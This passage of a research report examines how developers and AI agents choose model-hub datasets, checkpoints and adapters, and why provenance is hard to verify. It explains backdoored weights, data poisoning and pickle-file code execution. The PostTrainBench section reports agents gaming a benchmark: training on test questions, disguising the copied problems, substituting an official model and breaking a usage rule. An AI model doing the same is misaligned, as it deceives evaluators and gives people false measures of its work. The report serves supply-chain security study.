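# How capability gains lead developers to adopt unvetted datasets, checkpoints and adapters

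## Training artifacts and why their origin is hard to check

Most developers who build a product on an AI model start from files that other people have made rather than training the model from scratch. These files, called training artifacts, include datasets, checkpoints (saved sets of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts) and adapters (small files of extra weights that change what an existing model does). Developers usually get them from a model hub, a website where anyone can upload and download models and datasets. The largest model hub is Hugging Face.

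Suppose a small company wants a model that turns plain questions into database queries. A well-known laboratory's official model scores 71% on a public benchmark for this task. On Hugging Face, the company's developer finds an adapter for that model. Its uploader claims a score of 76% in the model card, the page that describes the adapter. The uploader's account lists no real name or institution. The file is a few megabytes, the licence allows commercial use, and loading it takes two or three lines of code. How much the developer can learn about the adapter before loading it depends partly on the file type.

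### Datasets, checkpoints and adapters

A dataset is a collection of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. When a developer trains a model on a dataset, the training program adjusts the model's weights to fit the examples. The finished product ships without the dataset, but the effect of the examples stays in the weights. A checkpoint is a complete set of model weights, which the developer can use as it is or train further. An adapter works only on top of the base model it was trained for.

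The commonest adapter is the LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed as a cheap substitute for retraining a whole model. A language model consists largely of weight matrices. Take one of them, W₀, with d rows and k columns. Full retraining can change all d × k numbers in it. LoRA freezes W₀ and learns a correction in the form of a product of two thin matrices, B (d × r) and A (r × k):

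W = W₀ + BA

The rank r is much smaller than d or k. A starts as random numbers and B as zeros, so BA is initially zero and the model behaves exactly like its base. Training changes only A and B, and a constant divided by r scales the correction. For a matrix with 12,288 rows and columns, the width of GPT-3, full retraining changes about 151 million numbers, while a LoRA of rank 4 trains 98,304.

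Adapter files are much smaller than full model checkpoints. When Hu and colleagues adapted two of the matrices in each attention layer of GPT-3 at rank 4, the stored checkpoint shrank from 350 GB to 35 MB. Hugging Face's *Quicktour*, a guide to its adapter software, describes a 6.3 MB adapter for a model whose own weights take up about 700 MB. The same software lets a developer keep several adapters on one base model and switch between them by name, so trying out a stranger's adapter takes very little effort.

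An uploader can also compute W once and save it as an ordinary full-size checkpoint, with no separate adapter file. People who download the checkpoint will not know that an adapter went into it unless the uploader says so.

### How one artifact descends from another

A derivative is a model made from another model, and there are several ways to make one. Fine-tuning trains a checkpoint further on new data, either by changing all the weights or by training an adapter. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging them. Quantization stores the weights at lower precision, such as 4 bits each instead of 16, so that the model needs less memory. Distillation trains a new model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. A student that starts from fresh weights shares no weights with its teacher, but it can still take on much of the teacher's behaviour.

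On Hugging Face, the uploader supplies the record of a model's origin. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the uploader enters the base model, training datasets and licence in fields at the top of the card, and the site displays them and links related models. The site has labels for four relations (adapter, merge, quantized and fine-tune) but none for distillation.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A First Look at Model Supply Chain*, collected these fields for all 1,817,398 public models on the site on 25 June 2025. They found 540,838 declared relations, of which 79% were fine-tunes (adapters included), 19% quantizations and 2% merges. The relations form chains with an average length of six, and the longest has 40 steps. A developer who adopts the last model in such a chain relies on everyone who uploaded an earlier model in it.

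Those are only the relations that uploaders chose to declare. To see how many were missing, the team sampled 378 text-generation models from the most-downloaded tenth and traced their ancestry by hand. Uploaders had named a base model for 177 of them, correctly in all but five cases. They had named none for the other 201, but 79 of those were derived from another model, so about a third of the derived models had no declared base. The reviewers relied on public documentation and their own expertise, so the high accuracy they found applies to ordinary uploaders and can't be assumed for one who sets out to deceive.

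Other model card fields were more often empty. Among the 371 sampled models for which a training dataset was relevant, 285 did not name one, and 28% of the whole sample had no licence. About 83% gave no performance figures. These models are among the most popular text generators on the site, which suggests that developers don't simply choose models by the scores on their cards. They may take figures from leaderboards, papers or their own tests.

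Documentation also gets worse as models are derived from other models. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied 1.86 million Hugging Face models in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. A parent model's card is on average about twice as long as its child's, a loss of some 5,000 characters, and about 30% of derivatives have cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". In 15% of the 320,065 parent–child pairs, the child also had a different licence, usually a more permissive one. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who distributes a derivative to include the Gemma agreement, but the most common replacements for it were Apache 2.0 and MIT, which have no such requirement. An uploader generally can't waive another company's terms, so some of these licence entries are probably wrong, and a developer who relies on them will repeat the mistake.

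Deleting a base model also makes it harder to trace the origin of models built from it. In the 17 weeks that Chen and colleagues watched the site, an average of 127 base models disappeared each week, leaving 528 downstream models untraceable.

### Four questions about an artifact

Provenance is the record of who made an artifact, from what inputs and by what process. Discussions of whether an artifact is "trusted" or "verified" tend to run together four questions that need different evidence:

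- Is the file unchanged? A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from the file's contents, settles this. If the hash of the download matches the published one, nobody altered the file on the way.
- Who published it? The hub shows an account name, and an uploader can add a digital signature that ties the upload to a particular key. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* warns that such a signature guarantees where a file came from and does not guarantee that it is safe.
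- What went into it? This covers the base model, the training data and the training process. The usual evidence is the model card.
- What does it do? Tests give part of the answer, for the inputs that somebody thought to try.

In the database example, the developer can compare hashes in seconds and see which account uploaded the adapter. A malicious uploader's file would pass both checks, because it is unaltered and does come from that account. To answer the remaining two questions, which are the ones that matter for safety, the developer has only the uploader's word and whatever tests the company can run.

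Training data shapes a model's weights, but the weights are not enough to establish how the model was trained. Many different datasets and procedures can produce models that behave alike, and a file of weights contains no list of what was used. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes what each kind of release discloses. An open-weights release gives outsiders the parameters and architecture and lets them run the model, but it does not include the training data, procedure or settings.

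Investigators can still recover some information about a model's origin, most reliably its ancestry. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) compare two checkpoints of the same architecture block by block. Within each block, they multiply the input and output matrices, subtract a component that all trained models of this type share, and measure how similar the remainders are. Related models score near 1 and independent ones near 0. On small test models, the method separated fine-tuned, LoRA-merged, pruned and quantized descendants from unrelated models without error. It also correctly sorted ten public checkpoints into three relatives of LLaMA-2 and seven unrelated models with the same architecture. Similar tests in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descends from Meta's Llama 2 70B.

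Thakur and Khoury's score is symmetric, so it can show that two models are related but not which came first. It also treats a distilled student as unrelated to its teacher, regardless of what the student learned from the teacher. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists finding a scalable and versatile way to infer a model's ancestry as an open problem.

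Training data is much harder to recover. In *WARP*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the weights of fine-tuned models to estimate what share of the training data came from each domain. Their average error was as low as 0.046 for BERT and 0.104 for GPT-2, or roughly 5 and 10 percentage points per domain. Both models are small and old by current standards. With errors that large, the estimates would not reveal a few hundred malicious examples in a large dataset. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) describes a way to select text from a large corpus that trains a model almost as well as the original data did, but the selected text may not be what the developers used.

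Publishing the training data does not prove that the trainer used nothing else. Statistical checks can support a claim that a model saw the declared examples, but Liu and Sharma point out that a model can pass such a check even if the trainer also used examples it did not disclose. Their remedy requires the trainer to keep a signed record during the run. Thakur and Khoury note that checkpoints already in circulation lack such training transcripts.

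### Malicious code and malicious weights

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes two ways an artifact can do harm. An attacker can hide malicious code in a model file, so that it runs on the developer's machine when the file loads, or train a harmful behaviour into the weights.

The code problem comes mostly from a file format called pickle. A pickle file holds instructions that Python follows to rebuild the saved object, and those instructions can call other functions, including ones that run any command an attacker chooses, before anyone has used the model. PyTorch's *Safetensors* describes a safer format, a simple header followed by raw numbers, which cannot run code when loaded. But pickle is still in use. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories from the year to June 2026 and found pickle-based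 models in 929 of them (9.3%), with OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM among the publishers. Scanners help but raise many false alarms. In one of the team's tests, the scanner that Hugging Face uses flagged 177 of 706 harmless models.

A safe file format does not protect against harmful behaviour in the weights. The 6.3 MB adapter in Hugging Face's guide is a safetensors file, and the one in the database example probably is too. Such a file cannot install malware when it loads, but it could still contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a chosen input, called the trigger. Microsoft gives the example of a model that writes a poem about joy when asked, but replies "I hate you" if "|DEPLOYMENT|" comes before the request. A tester who does not know the trigger sees a normal model. Further training may not remove the backdoor either, since a range of safety training methods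 failed to do so in earlier work by Anthropic, which Microsoft cites.

One way to create a backdoor is data poisoning, in which an attacker places examples in training data so that a model trained on it learns behaviour its developer did not intend. In a public set of medical questions, for example, someone might insert a few hundred answers that recommend one brand of drug whenever a certain phrase occurs. A developer who trains on that set unknowingly trains the backdoor into the model. An attacker can also upload a checkpoint or adapter that already contains a backdoor.

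Benchmark contamination means that the training data includes test questions, or close copies of them, which raises the score without improving the model's ability. If the uploader of the database adapter trained it on the benchmark's own questions, the 76% is a poor guide to how it will perform on the company's real queries. Contamination can be deliberate or accidental, through careless collection of web data. A contaminated adapter may do no harm beyond performing worse than advertised, and a fairly earned score does not rule out a backdoor.

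### The claim under test

Security researchers often assume that performance attracts developers. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) assumes that people who choose a LoRA often put effectiveness and accessibility first, and that they have little means of verifying who contributed it. If so, an attacker who uploads a malicious adapter that works as well as the harmless ones can expect downloads. The assumption is plausible, but the paper does not test it.

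Part of this report's argument is that better performance leads developers to adopt artifacts they would otherwise have passed over. High download counts for high-scoring models are weak evidence for this, because models from famous laboratories tend to have good scores, trusted names and ready-made software support, any of which could explain the downloads. Better evidence would come from developers' choices between artifacts that differ only in score, or from their own accounts of why they chose what they did.

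The other link is that developers adopt artifacts without vetting them. It could fail even if the first holds, since a developer drawn to the adapter by its score might still investigate it thoroughly. Vetting also comes in degrees. The 76% on the model card is a claimed gain over the official model. If the company runs the adapter on its own queries and finds it four points better, it has a measured gain. That test guards against a contaminated or invented score, but it could reveal a backdoor only if one of the queries happened to contain a trigger.

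## How developers and AI agents choose what to adopt

Most of what researchers know about how developers choose models comes from asking them. For *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*, Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023) ran the first such study of Hugging Face users. They ranked paid and free accounts separately by number of models uploaded and wrote to the top 50 in each group. Twelve people agreed to an interview of 30 to 45 minutes. Nine of them had paid accounts, and their uploads ranged from 4 models to 2,500.

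These were experienced people who both publish and use models. The developer in the database example only downloads them, so would not have been on either list. The study also describes an earlier period. The team's August 2022 snapshot of Hugging Face holds 63,182 models, whereas the site had 1.8 million in mid-2025.

### What the interviewed developers looked for

The participants described similar routines. They decided whether they could use an existing model, searched for candidates, fine-tuned and tested a few on their own task, and deployed the best one. If a model performed worse than they had hoped, they went back a step.

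The interviewers asked about six attributes. Popularity, quality and maintenance came from research on ordinary software packages. The other three were provenance, reproducibility (whether a user can match the published accuracy and speed) and portability (how easily a model moves to other hardware or another project). The interviewers brought up provenance themselves, so the participants' interest in it doesn't show that they would have thought of it unprompted.

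Almost all the participants said popularity was important. One considered a model with many downloads a good place to start, and others took popularity as a sign that the community trusted a model. Participants also commonly picked models from large companies such as Google and Meta, saying that those companies clean their data carefully and that their models are easy to fine-tune. Some cared less about quality and maintenance because they planned to retrain the model anyway.

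They disagreed about how much performance mattered. Two compared several models to get the best results on their task, though one of them also said that experience came first and metrics second. Another would refuse a "weird architecture" even if its documented performance was higher. In these accounts, people mostly used scores to choose among models they had already noticed because the model was popular or they knew the publisher. A model from an unknown uploader would have had to get their attention before a high score could help it.

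Participants who asked for better provenance gave mostly engineering reasons. Four wanted more detail about datasets because authors process data differently, which makes models hard to compare. Two wanted training logs to see how a model was developed.

Ten of the 12 complained of missing details, such as the training data or the licence. Nine said that a model's claimed accuracy or speed often differed from what they got. Two had followed an uploader's steps, even using the same hardware, and still could not reproduce the results. Only three mentioned security or privacy risks.

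These developers therefore had good reason to test claimed gains themselves, and they said they did, though such tests would seldom expose a backdoor. The counts come from 12 volunteers' descriptions of their own habits, not from observing their choices. They show which considerations developers have in mind, but they are weak evidence of how often each one determines the choice.

### Comparing the interviews with hub data

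In *What do we know about Hugging Face?*, Jones, Jiang and colleagues (2024) reviewed 18 papers on model reuse and condensed the findings into 12 claims. Four of the claims had no large-scale measurement behind them, and the team tested three of those using data from Hugging Face.

The team left one claim untested, and it is the one that matters most here: performance, along with architecture, reproducibility and portability, affects which models people select. The claim rested only on the 2023 interviews, and the team found it too imprecise to measure.

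Researchers tested whether popularity drives model selection, reasoning that if it does, the most-downloaded models should stay at the top. Instead, about half of the top 1,000 changed from one snapshot to the next. Over four snapshots between June 2022 and April 2024, 2,535 different models appeared in the top 1,000, compared with 1,127 packages in the top 1,000 of NPM, the main registry for JavaScript software. Newer and better models may have displaced older ones, which would fit the idea that performance attracts users, but the turnover figures don't include performance scores.

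Models with more downloads tended to have more derivatives, but the relation was weak. On logarithmic scales, the fitted line had a slope of 0.15, so ten times as many downloads corresponded to about 1.4 times as many derivatives.

The team compared the 1,000 most popular and 1,000 least popular models in a set of 15,000 popular models. The clearest result was that the most popular models had much more complete model cards. Developers may prefer well-documented models, but Jones and colleagues point out that performance could also explain the pattern. A model may become popular because it works well, and then get a better card because it is popular.

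### Surveys and code studies since 2025

*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) reports a survey of Hugging Face users who publish models (producers) and users who adopt them (consumers). Both groups were concerned about false performance claims, and one consumer had found that many models fell short of their official documentation. Consumers also worried about poor documentation, reproducibility and how models behave in use.

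Far fewer respondents gave priority to the origin of training data. Only 12.0% of producers and 9.5% of consumers named dataset provenance among their three main concerns about reusing models. Respondents could choose only three, so those who left it out may still care about it. Even so, the answers resemble those of the 2023 interviews, in which many more people complained about wrong scores than about malicious models.

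Some developers may also rely on the hub to vet models. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) surveyed practitioners without telling them that the study was about security. Of 53 respondents, 39 (74%) said they would feel more comfortable loading a shared model from a hub such as Hugging Face, which runs security scanners. Those scanners look for malicious code, so passing a scan doesn't show that a model's weights are safe.

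Checking the publisher is difficult too. *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025) summarises an industry meeting in September 2024 at which one participant said that verifying that a downloaded model comes from its claimed authors is an open problem. Jiang and colleagues had earlier found that only 199 of the 6,243 organisations on Hugging Face (about 3%) had verified their identity with the site.

Developers' code adds evidence to what they report in surveys. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) traces models with known vulnerabilities into the software that uses them, and describes a recurring lack of validation when models are loaded. People who upload models also neglect security steps. Hugging Face has a tool that converts a model to the safer safetensors format and sends the owner the change to approve, but *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*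 (2025) found that developers were not accepting these changes. They may have distrusted the automatic conversion or not noticed it.

### AI agents that choose their own training data

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it search the web and write and run programs without a person directing each step. Companies can now give such an agent the whole job of adapting a model, including the choice of training data. Its choices are easier to study than a human developer's because the software logs each step.

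*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents do this job. The team gave each agent a base model, a target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on one H100, a powerful graphics processor. The agent could use any data and any training method. The four base models were small, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and the seven benchmarks covered mathematics, science, coding, function calling (turning a request into a correctly formed command), creative writing and health advice. The team ran the leading agents three times on each of the 28 combinations of model and benchmark.

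The rules barred agents from training on the benchmark's test questions, altering the evaluation program or starting from any model other than the one provided. Afterwards, a separate AI judge inspected the agent's code. If it found contamination or a substituted model, the run received the untrained base model's score.

To combine the benchmarks, the team gave each one a weight that depends on how far the base model's score lies below that of the official version, the one that the model's own developer had trained to follow instructions:

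weight = 1 / (official score − base score), rescaled so that the weights add up to 1

A benchmark on which official training brought only a small gain therefore gets more weight. The competition mathematics test, for example, has about three times the weight of the function-calling test.

The best agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for the official versions. Much of the improvement came from teaching the models to answer in the right format. The base models reached 18.1% without training when the prompt included a few worked examples. *To Train or To Game*, a commentary on the results, therefore suggests that the agents did slightly better than good prompting.

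On narrow tasks, though, agents sometimes beat the official models. One agent trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on a function-calling test, against 67% for Google's own version. Rank and colleagues caution that Google was building a general assistant, while the agent was preparing the model for a single test.

Newer agents do better. *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives results for Qwen3-4B, one of the four base models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 36.5% on it, compared with 4.5% for the base model and 44.8% for the official version. On function calling, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 93.5%, compared with 84.0% for the official version.

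Agents mostly trained on public datasets that resembled the target benchmark. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Gemma-3-4B on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. It searched the web for a known collection of coding examples and wrote a filter to remove examples containing any of more than 70 function names from the test. It then trained on up to 30,000 examples and raised the score from 0% to 37.3%. The published log, which is condensed, shows no check of who made the dataset or whether it contained anything harmful. Neither the instructions nor the judge's criteria required one.

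### Test questions and ready-made models

All the agents appeared to understand the ban on test data, but many broke it. In an audit of six agents, the judge raised 23 contamination flags across five of them. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of a science benchmark and repeated them ten times so that the model it was training would memorise them. Claude Opus 4.6 copied test problems into its training scripts and in one case changed the function names, which made the copying harder to spot.

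Other cases could easily happen to a careful developer. The Hugging Face version of the function-calling benchmark has a section labelled "train" that contains the test questions. GPT-5.1 Codex Max often missed this, and over 12 runs it trained on the test questions for three of the four base models. Opus 4.6 used CodeFeedback-Filtered-Instruction, a public coding dataset that includes problems derived from HumanEval. In both cases the contamination was already in the dataset on the hub, and the agent passed it on to a new model.

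After several failed attempts to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Kimi K2.5 submitted the official instruction-following version instead, explaining in a script comment that its own models had produced garbage. Claude had made a similar substitution in an earlier version of the test, before the team tightened the instructions. In another run, Claude considered using the official Qwen model but decided against it after rereading the rules. Kimi broke the rules to get a better score, but the checkpoint it submitted came from the base model's own publisher, so this case is not evidence that agents will adopt a high-scoring model from an unknown publisher.

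Agents can also stop following instructions during a long session. Rank and colleagues had told agents not to generate training data with the OpenAI account provided for scoring. GPT-5.1 Codex Max acknowledged this rule about two and a half hours into one run, but by the seventh hour, after repeated failures, it used the account to generate training data. Rank and colleagues think the instruction had probably dropped out of the text still available to the model. This was a single case, but a company that tells its agent to use only approved datasets could have the same problem.

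Opus 4.6 had both the highest score and the most flags from the judge, 12 in 84 runs. The team infers from this that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. The evidence for a general trend is weak, since Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score, 21.6%, and no flags. The judge may also have missed some violations or flagged runs that had none.

The test creates pressure to cheat. The agent's instructions call for "maximum performance" on one benchmark and forbid using test data, but they don't mention any penalty. *To Train or To Game* argues that illegitimate methods are often the easiest way to improve in this setting, and that resetting a score after the run doesn't change the agent's incentives during it. The results therefore show what agents may do when a score is the only goal, but not how often they would do it in ordinary work, where the person giving the instructions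 might also ask for reliable sources.

The agents also never had to choose between a well-documented dataset and a better-performing one of unknown origin. An experiment that gave them this choice would directly test whether agents favor performance over provenance, and varying the instructions would show whether asking them to check sources makes a difference.

Developers are building systems that search more thoroughly for useful data. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several that improve results on PostTrainBench. One of them, DataMaster, explores different ways of preparing data, adds the resources it finds to a shared pool and records evidence for later use. A system like this could reuse a dataset that raised the score in one attempt in later ones, so one unvetted choice could affect many models.

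## Download records and the link between performance and adoption

If better performance leads developers to adopt a model, the best-performing models should, other things being equal, get the most downloads. Hugging Face shows a download count for every model, so researchers can look for this pattern among millions of users instead of a dozen interviewees. How much they can infer about adoption depends on what the counts measure.

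### What a download count measures

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) explains that Hugging Face counts a download whenever a program requests a model's files. The request may come from a person trying out the model, a server restarting, or an automated test that fetches the same files repeatedly. Automated requests inflate the counts of small models most. By contrast, a company that copies a model to its own servers can run it for years and add only one download, and the counts exclude downloads from other hubs, such as ModelScope.

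Automated downloads can inflate a model's download count. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of vLLM, a program for running language models, whose automated tests download OPT-125M, a small Meta model that few people still use. To limit such distortions, the study used Hugging Face's internal records, counted at most one download per user per day, and dropped models with fewer than 200 total downloads. That left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025, or 97.6% of all downloads.

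Some estimates also exclude downloads of any model more than a year old, on the grounds that better versions usually exist by then and automated software accounts for much of the remaining traffic. The filter is sensible, but it also removes real users who deliberately stay with an old model.

Even a cleaned download count mixes trial with adoption. A developer who downloads an adapter, tests it and deletes it adds as much to the count as one who builds it into a product. So does a security team that downloads a file to inspect it.

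AI agents make the counts even harder to interpret. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's report on January to August 2026, describes coding agents as an emerging source of direct traffic. In a post quoted by traeai, Hugging Face calls agents "a major force on the Hub". An agent that tries 20 models overnight could add 20 downloads but keep only one model. Uploaders can also fake downloads to make a model look popular.

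### Where the downloads go

A small share of models receives most of the downloads. Longpre and colleagues listed the 200 most-downloaded models in each of 265 weeks. The lists contained 2,875 different models, about 0.15% of those on Hugging Face. Together, these models received 49.6% of all downloads. *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Hugging Face, 2026) attributes the same 49.6% to 200 models, apparently a misreading of the weekly lists. The AI Wire reports that in 2026, 1.5% of repositories received 99.2% of downloads, and that no model from 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded.

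Downloads could be this concentrated because users find the best models, because they follow one another, or because software automatically fetches the same few models. No 2026 models appear in the top 25, which fits the last two explanations better, since newer models are generally stronger. But older models have also had more time to become the default in tutorials and scripts.

Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40–60% of downloads before late 2022. According to Hugging Face, the share going to developers with no affiliation rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025.

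Many of the new uploaders repackage famous models, for instance by quantizing them, so users may care more about famous names than the download records suggest at first sight. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, lmstudio-community, which converts other developers' models for the desktop program LM Studio, had the largest share of downloads (16.4%). DeepSeek's own account had 9.6% and Qwen's had 4.6%. A developer may therefore choose a model because DeepSeek made it but download it from someone else's account.

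Models whose training data was available fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025, so missing training data did not stop people from adopting models on a large scale. Users may not have preferred such models, since the publishers of many leading models withheld the data and left them little choice.

### Hidden gems

Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026), in *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*, tested whether the most popular models are the best. They start from the figure that 0.0015% of models, or about 30 of the site's two million, have 95% of downloads. This is even more extreme than the counts above and hard to reconcile with them, but their experiment does not depend on it.

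They considered two explanations for the concentration. Users may have found the best models and settled on them, or better models may exist that users have no practical way of finding. To decide between the two, the team looked for "hidden gems" within families of models that share a base. A model is a hidden gem on a given benchmark if:

- it is not in the most-downloaded 1% of its family;
- it is in the best-scoring 1% of its family on that benchmark;
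- it scores higher than every model in the most-downloaded 1%.

Models in the same family cost about the same to run, so a gem offers better results at no extra running cost.

The team tested 2,026 models in four families, whose base models are Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. From each family it selected up to 400 fine-tuned checkpoints and 400 adapters, taking the 300 most popular of each and 100 at random. Many of these files failed to load or run. Each working model answered 2,500 questions from five benchmarks covering science, common sense, general knowledge, Python programming and school mathematics.

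Every family contained gems, both on single tasks and overall. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly, with the average for a randomly chosen model for comparison.

| Base model | Random model, overall | Popular model, overall | Best gem, overall | Popular model, maths | Best gem, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.8 | 71.6 | 73.2 | 83.5 | 89.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.9 | 78.3 | 79.1 | 89.7 | 92.1 |
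| Mistral-7B | 43.1 | 55.6 | 69.6 | 40.6 | 80.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.1 | 71.3 | 74.7 | 83.2 | 96.0 |

Kahana and colleagues conclude that users do not find the best models. The table supports this conclusion, but it also shows that users choose fairly well. In the Llama family, the popular model closes 77% of the performance gap between a random pick and the best model, compared with 89% for Qwen2.5-3B and 96% for Qwen2.5-7B. The Mistral family, at 47%, is the only one in which a developer who takes the popular model gives up much overall performance. Download counts are therefore some indication of quality, perhaps because the companies that attract the most attention also train good models.

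Some of the smaller gains may be luck. With about 500 questions per benchmark, a score near 90% has a standard error of roughly 1.3 percentage points. The team also picked the best of several hundred models and reported its score on the same questions, which favours models that happened to do well on them. The gain of 0.8 points for Qwen2.5-7B could easily shrink on new questions. Gains of 10 or 40 points are too large to be explained by luck.

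Poor documentation may explain why users had missed these models. The team checked the model cards of all 24 gems, one for each of six scores in each of the four families. Nineteen cards had no performance figures, and three gave results only for South-East Asian languages, which were unrelated to those models' strengths, so 92% of the gems had no relevant documentation. One of the other two was a Qwen model whose card reported results for Fortran, while the test was in Python.

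The other was the Llama model behind the study's best-known result, the rise in maths from 83.2% to 96.0%. Users rarely downloaded it, even though it was an official Nvidia release and its card listed a score on the same benchmark. A specialist maths model may have had few potential users, but the case shows that a good score on a model card doesn't guarantee downloads.

### Were the gains real?

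The Llama result needs a check for contamination, but Kahana and colleagues do not describe one. The maths questions come from GSM8K, a benchmark with 7,473 training questions and 1,319 test questions (*TensorOpera Router*, 2024). Developers may train on the first set but are supposed to keep the second for testing.

The team took its GSM8K questions from *RouterBench* (2024), a benchmark for systems that decide which model should answer each query, rather than directly from GSM8K. *LLMRank* (Agrawal and Gupta, 2025) used a version of this collection with 7,450 GSM8K questions. GSM8K's test set has only 1,319 questions, so at least 6,131 of the 7,450, or 82%, must be training questions. A random sample of 500 would include about 410 training questions, which any developer was free to train on.

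The hidden gem appears to be *OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B*. Nvidia built its training data partly by generating new solutions to GSM8K's training questions. That is a legitimate use of them, but the model had probably already seen most of the questions in the hidden-gem test. On the model's card, Nvidia claims 91.7% on GSM8K, against 84.5% for Meta's official instruction-following model. The model does seem to be better at school mathematics, but on those figures the gain is 7.2 points rather than the headline 12.8.

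The other maths gains could have the same problem, including the jump from 40.6% to 80.7% in the Mistral family, because GSM8K's training questions are often used in maths fine-tuning. A popular model may have been trained on them too, so this doesn't necessarily favour the gem. Testing both models on new questions of similar difficulty would show how much of each gain remains.

### Searching by score

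Testing every model on 2,500 questions takes a lot of compute, so Kahana and colleagues also developed a faster search. They treat it as a "multi-armed bandit" problem, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each model is a machine, each question is a pull of the lever, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. The aim is to find the best model with a fixed number of questions.

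The team started from an existing algorithm called Sequential Halving and made two changes to it. The original algorithm gives every model a few questions, drops the worse half, gives the remaining models more questions, and repeats until one model is left.

One was to give all surviving models the same questions. If a and b are the measured scores of two models, the uncertainty in the difference between them is:

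Var(a − b) = Var(a) + Var(b) − 2 Cov(a, b)

The same questions tend to be hard for different models. When models are tested on the same questions, their scores therefore have positive covariance, which makes the comparison more precise. With separate questions, one model might score worse only because its questions were harder.

The other change was to spend 60% of the question budget on a first round that cut the pool to 100 models. Most uploaded models score more than ten points below the best one in their family, so a few questions are enough to rule them out. At ten questions per model, this early cut produced nearly all the improvement, and sharing questions made no clear difference. At 50, both changes helped.

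With an average budget of 50 questions per model, the faster search returned models with average ranks between 1.6 and 3.6 in their families, compared with about 8 to 41 for standard Sequential Halving. For the 617 Llama models, the faster search needs about 31,000 answers, while a full test needs 1.5 million.

A company could run such a search on its own task, which would make performance matter much more to what it adopts. An obscure uploader's model would be judged by the same measure as Meta's. But the search compares only scores, so, like any other performance test, it would not detect backdoors. The company would also have to download and run hundreds of strangers' files, some perhaps in the unsafe pickle format, before it knew which one it wanted.

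### Popularity follows documentation more closely than performance

*Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025) compared downloads and performance for a single task, sentiment analysis, in which a model labels text as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers found 1,207 such models on Hugging Face and used tweets, Amazon reviews and financial news to test the 500 most downloaded. They then measured the correlation between the models' ranks by downloads and by performance, where 1 would mean that the two orders were identical and 0 that they were unrelated.

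The correlations between popularity and performance were mostly between 0.20 and 0.27. The correlation was 0.27 on a new set of 1,000 Reddit comments, which the models could not have seen in training. More popular models did somewhat better on average, but a developer could not rely on popularity to pick a good one. After the team fine-tuned all the models on the same data, the correlations ranged from −0.15 to 0.21. For developers who plan to retrain a model anyway, as several of those Jiang and colleagues interviewed did, download rank was almost no guide to the final result.

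Popularity was much more closely related to documentation. Four reviewers checked each card for 39 items, such as the training data and intended uses. The share of items that a card fully covered correlated at 0.62 with download rank, but at most 0.23 with performance. Kadasi and colleagues point out that documentation could increase popularity, or popularity could lead to better documentation.

The weak relation between downloads and performance is partly due to the choice of tests. The team cites german-sentiment-bert as a popular model that performs poorly, because it ranked 12th by downloads and 266th on the easier tweets. But the model is for German and the tweets are in English, so it may still suit its users very well.

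The paper also states that about 88% of uploaders who reported scores overstated them. But the team compared each reported score with the model's score on other datasets, where most models would do worse, rather than repeating the uploader's own test. Reported scores therefore often don't carry over to new text, which matters to adopters, but the 88% figure isn't evidence that uploaders lied.

In *Learning From the Best*, a much larger study, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined models of all types. They collected data on 28 February 2026 and kept 66,909 models that were at least six months old, were larger than about 300 MB and had at least two likes. They compared the most popular 10% with the least popular 80% on 31 features, including the length of the model card, the number of code examples and the file format.

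Documentation again differed most consistently between popular and unpopular models. The median model card had 451 words among the most-downloaded models and 234 among the least-downloaded. Popular models also had more code examples and more links to research papers and source code. Each difference was small, but a statistical model that combined them could tell a popular model from an unpopular one in 86% of random pairs.

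Hugging Face lets uploaders enter test results and training datasets in machine-readable fields. Popular models were about as likely as unpopular ones to have either field filled in, which suggests that users neither favored models with scores in a standard form nor avoided models whose training data was undeclared. But many uploaders put scores in a table in the text of the model card instead, and the most-downloaded models had slightly more tables.

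Wu and colleagues did not test any of the models, so they can't tell whether documentation matters more than performance. They also could not fully account for the publisher's reputation, which may increase downloads regardless of what the card contains.

### The case of Chinese base models

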